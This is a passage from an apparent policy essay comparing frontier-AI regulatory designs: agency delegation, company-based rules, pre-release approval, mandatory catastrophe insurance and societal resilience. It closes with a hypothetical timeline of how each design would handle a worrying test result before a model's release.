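Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. Winter and Bullock would let an agency revise definitions without a new statute, and their main example is SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million. In January 2025, a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed another bill to change the figure, whereas an agency could have acted much faster. The agency would also have had to lower the compute threshold, because the base model used only about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's minimum.

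Delegation mainly addresses the pacing problem, but it also helps with the information half of the dilemma, because legislators can leave details open until officials know more. It would be especially useful for incident reporting. California's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover the break-ins of 2026, and widening it requires legislation. Mehta would have officials review the reporting categories at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new kinds of danger.

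Agencies are not always fast, however. Even the emergency drilling rule that followed Deepwater Horizon took 177 days. Officials can also loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. Winter and Bullock concede that delegation weakens democratic control and that the US Supreme Court has been limiting such delegation. Agencies also can't change everything in a law. The EU's AI Act lets officials revise much of the detail but not its focus on models, so companies often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one.

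### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying the law to companies. It would cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeded a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Banks and insurers already work under company-level rules, partly because their risky products change quickly.

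They argue mainly that training computation is becoming a less useful measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which gave better answers when it used more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training computation has also become harder to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run, and a law would have to specify whether that computation counts.

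Regulating the company addresses the information half of the dilemma, because officials do not need to know which model will be dangerous. The duties can also apply before training starts and cover problems not tied to any one model, such as sabotage by an employee. But Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the duties should be, so a company-based law could be as weak as SB 53 or as strict as a licence. It would also miss a small firm that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

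The American state laws already combine the two approaches, but they use a revenue threshold. Spending would be a better test, because a lab with rich investors and no product can train a frontier model while earning almost nothing.

### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release, as for medicines, most directly addresses the power half of the dilemma, which is that a technology is hard to control once people depend on it. The government decides before customers depend on the model, and the developer has to supply the evidence. A regulator can also refuse approval because the evidence is incomplete, which is how Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market.

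The weakness is the quality of that evidence. A drug trial tests a medicine for a particular disease by comparing patients who took it with patients who did not. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and because of the evaluation gap, good results before release may predict little about its behavior afterward. An examiner might approve a dangerous model, or refuse nearly everything to be safe.

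Winter and Bullock oppose a licensing system that would allow only models already proven safe. They argue that restrictions in democracies may not lower the overall risk, since authoritarian states would keep developing AI, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also blame the heavy regulation of nuclear power for deaths from air pollution that cheap reactors could have prevented. These are good arguments against demanding proof of safety, but they are weaker against a system that covered only a few frontier models and required the government to decide by a deadline and give reasons.

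### Making insurers price the risk

An insurer can charge a careless company more than a careful one and change the price as it learns. This addresses the information half of the dilemma by giving the insurer a financial reason to estimate the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, examines when insurance reduces harm. It may not always do so, because an insured company has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

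One argument for requiring AI developers to carry insurance is that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $20 million a year, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the law made it buy $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, and the insurer would want to inspect the company's safeguards.

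Developers are unlikely to buy such cover voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a law requiring them to insure only against catastrophes, through a specialised insurer that the major developers would ideally own together. Shared ownership would give each developer a reason to monitor the others. The requirement would also stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

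Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and should do the same for the most severe AI risks. That would at least make insurers write down their assumptions. But they can describe a bomb and the building it would damage much more precisely than an AI failure nobody has seen. In other industries, some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

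### Strengthening society's defences

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) favours many kinds of defence and calls resilience the most neglected. Bengio and colleagues' examples of resilience include stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. Resilience largely avoids the power half of the dilemma, because it does not require anyone to control a model. A hospital with secure computers is safer even from an attacker using a model whose published weights nobody can recall. Resilience also takes less foresight, since a system for detecting epidemics is useful whatever their origin.

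This view depends on how fast AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they also consider "normal" despite their enormous effects. In the later essay, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' capabilities. If they are right, society may have time to adapt.

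But a hospital's slow procedures don't delay criminals. Defenders face the same obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe, so if Kapoor and colleagues are right, many defences will probably arrive late. They recognise part of this problem and call for serious institutional reform. Resilience also shifts costs from developers to everyone else unless the law makes developers contribute. It is compatible with disclosure laws, and Bommasani himself co-wrote the California report that shaped SB 53.

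### Two months before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 September 2027. On 1 July its testers find that the model can guide novices through several hard steps of a harmless laboratory task, chosen because it resembles work on a dangerous pathogen. The result is alarming but inconclusive. The next table shows what could happen in the remaining 62 days under hypothetical versions of three designs, each with a duty to report such findings within 15 days.

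| Date | Radical optionality | If-then statute | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 July | The agency hires experts and arranges access for testing | The legislature sets the threshold and the safeguards | The company applies on 3 June, 90 days ahead |
| 1 July | The company makes the finding | The statute bars release if the finding meets the threshold | The company makes the finding |
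| By 16 July | The agency receives a report | The agency receives a report | The agency adds the finding to the application |
| By mid-August | The agency finishes its own tests and warns health authorities | Outside testers try to defeat the new safeguards | The agency asks for more data or refuses |
| 1 September | The company may release the model | The company may release it if the safeguards have held | The company may release it only with written consent |

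Under radical optionality, the agency would have good information and could ask the company to wait. If the company refused, Congress would have 47 days from the report to pass a law, far fewer than the 257 it took after the elixir deaths. The government might improvise with export controls, as it did against Mythos and Fable, but that would depend on who was in office.

The if-then statute is the fastest of the three if the finding is clear, because nobody has to make a new decision. If the finding is ambiguous, the outcome depends on how the trigger is worded. If the law applies only once the capability is certain, the company can commission a longer study and release the model before the study ends. The Carnegie Endowment suggests a margin of safety, so that safeguards become compulsory when tests show a model is close to the capability. The regulator could then hold the model back until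 the study was finished. But the company would still run the tests, and if it had tested less carefully in July, it might have found nothing.

If the model needs approval before release, the regulator does not have to settle by 1 September whether it is dangerous, because doubt is enough to withhold approval. That advantage depends on whether the regulator's silence counts as approval. Under a rule like the 1938 drug law, the company could release the model on 2 August, 60 days after applying, unless an examiner had objected by then.

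Both designs need the expert staff that Winter and Bullock want, because someone has to judge the safeguards or the application. People who favour stricter rules therefore have reason to support radical optionality too.

The company's researchers may keep using the model throughout July and August. The if-then statute offers some protection during this time because its rules on storing the weights apply as soon as the model meets the threshold. A law that governs only release offers no protection against theft or loss of control, so harm could occur before the regulator refuses approval, even if it refuses on time.
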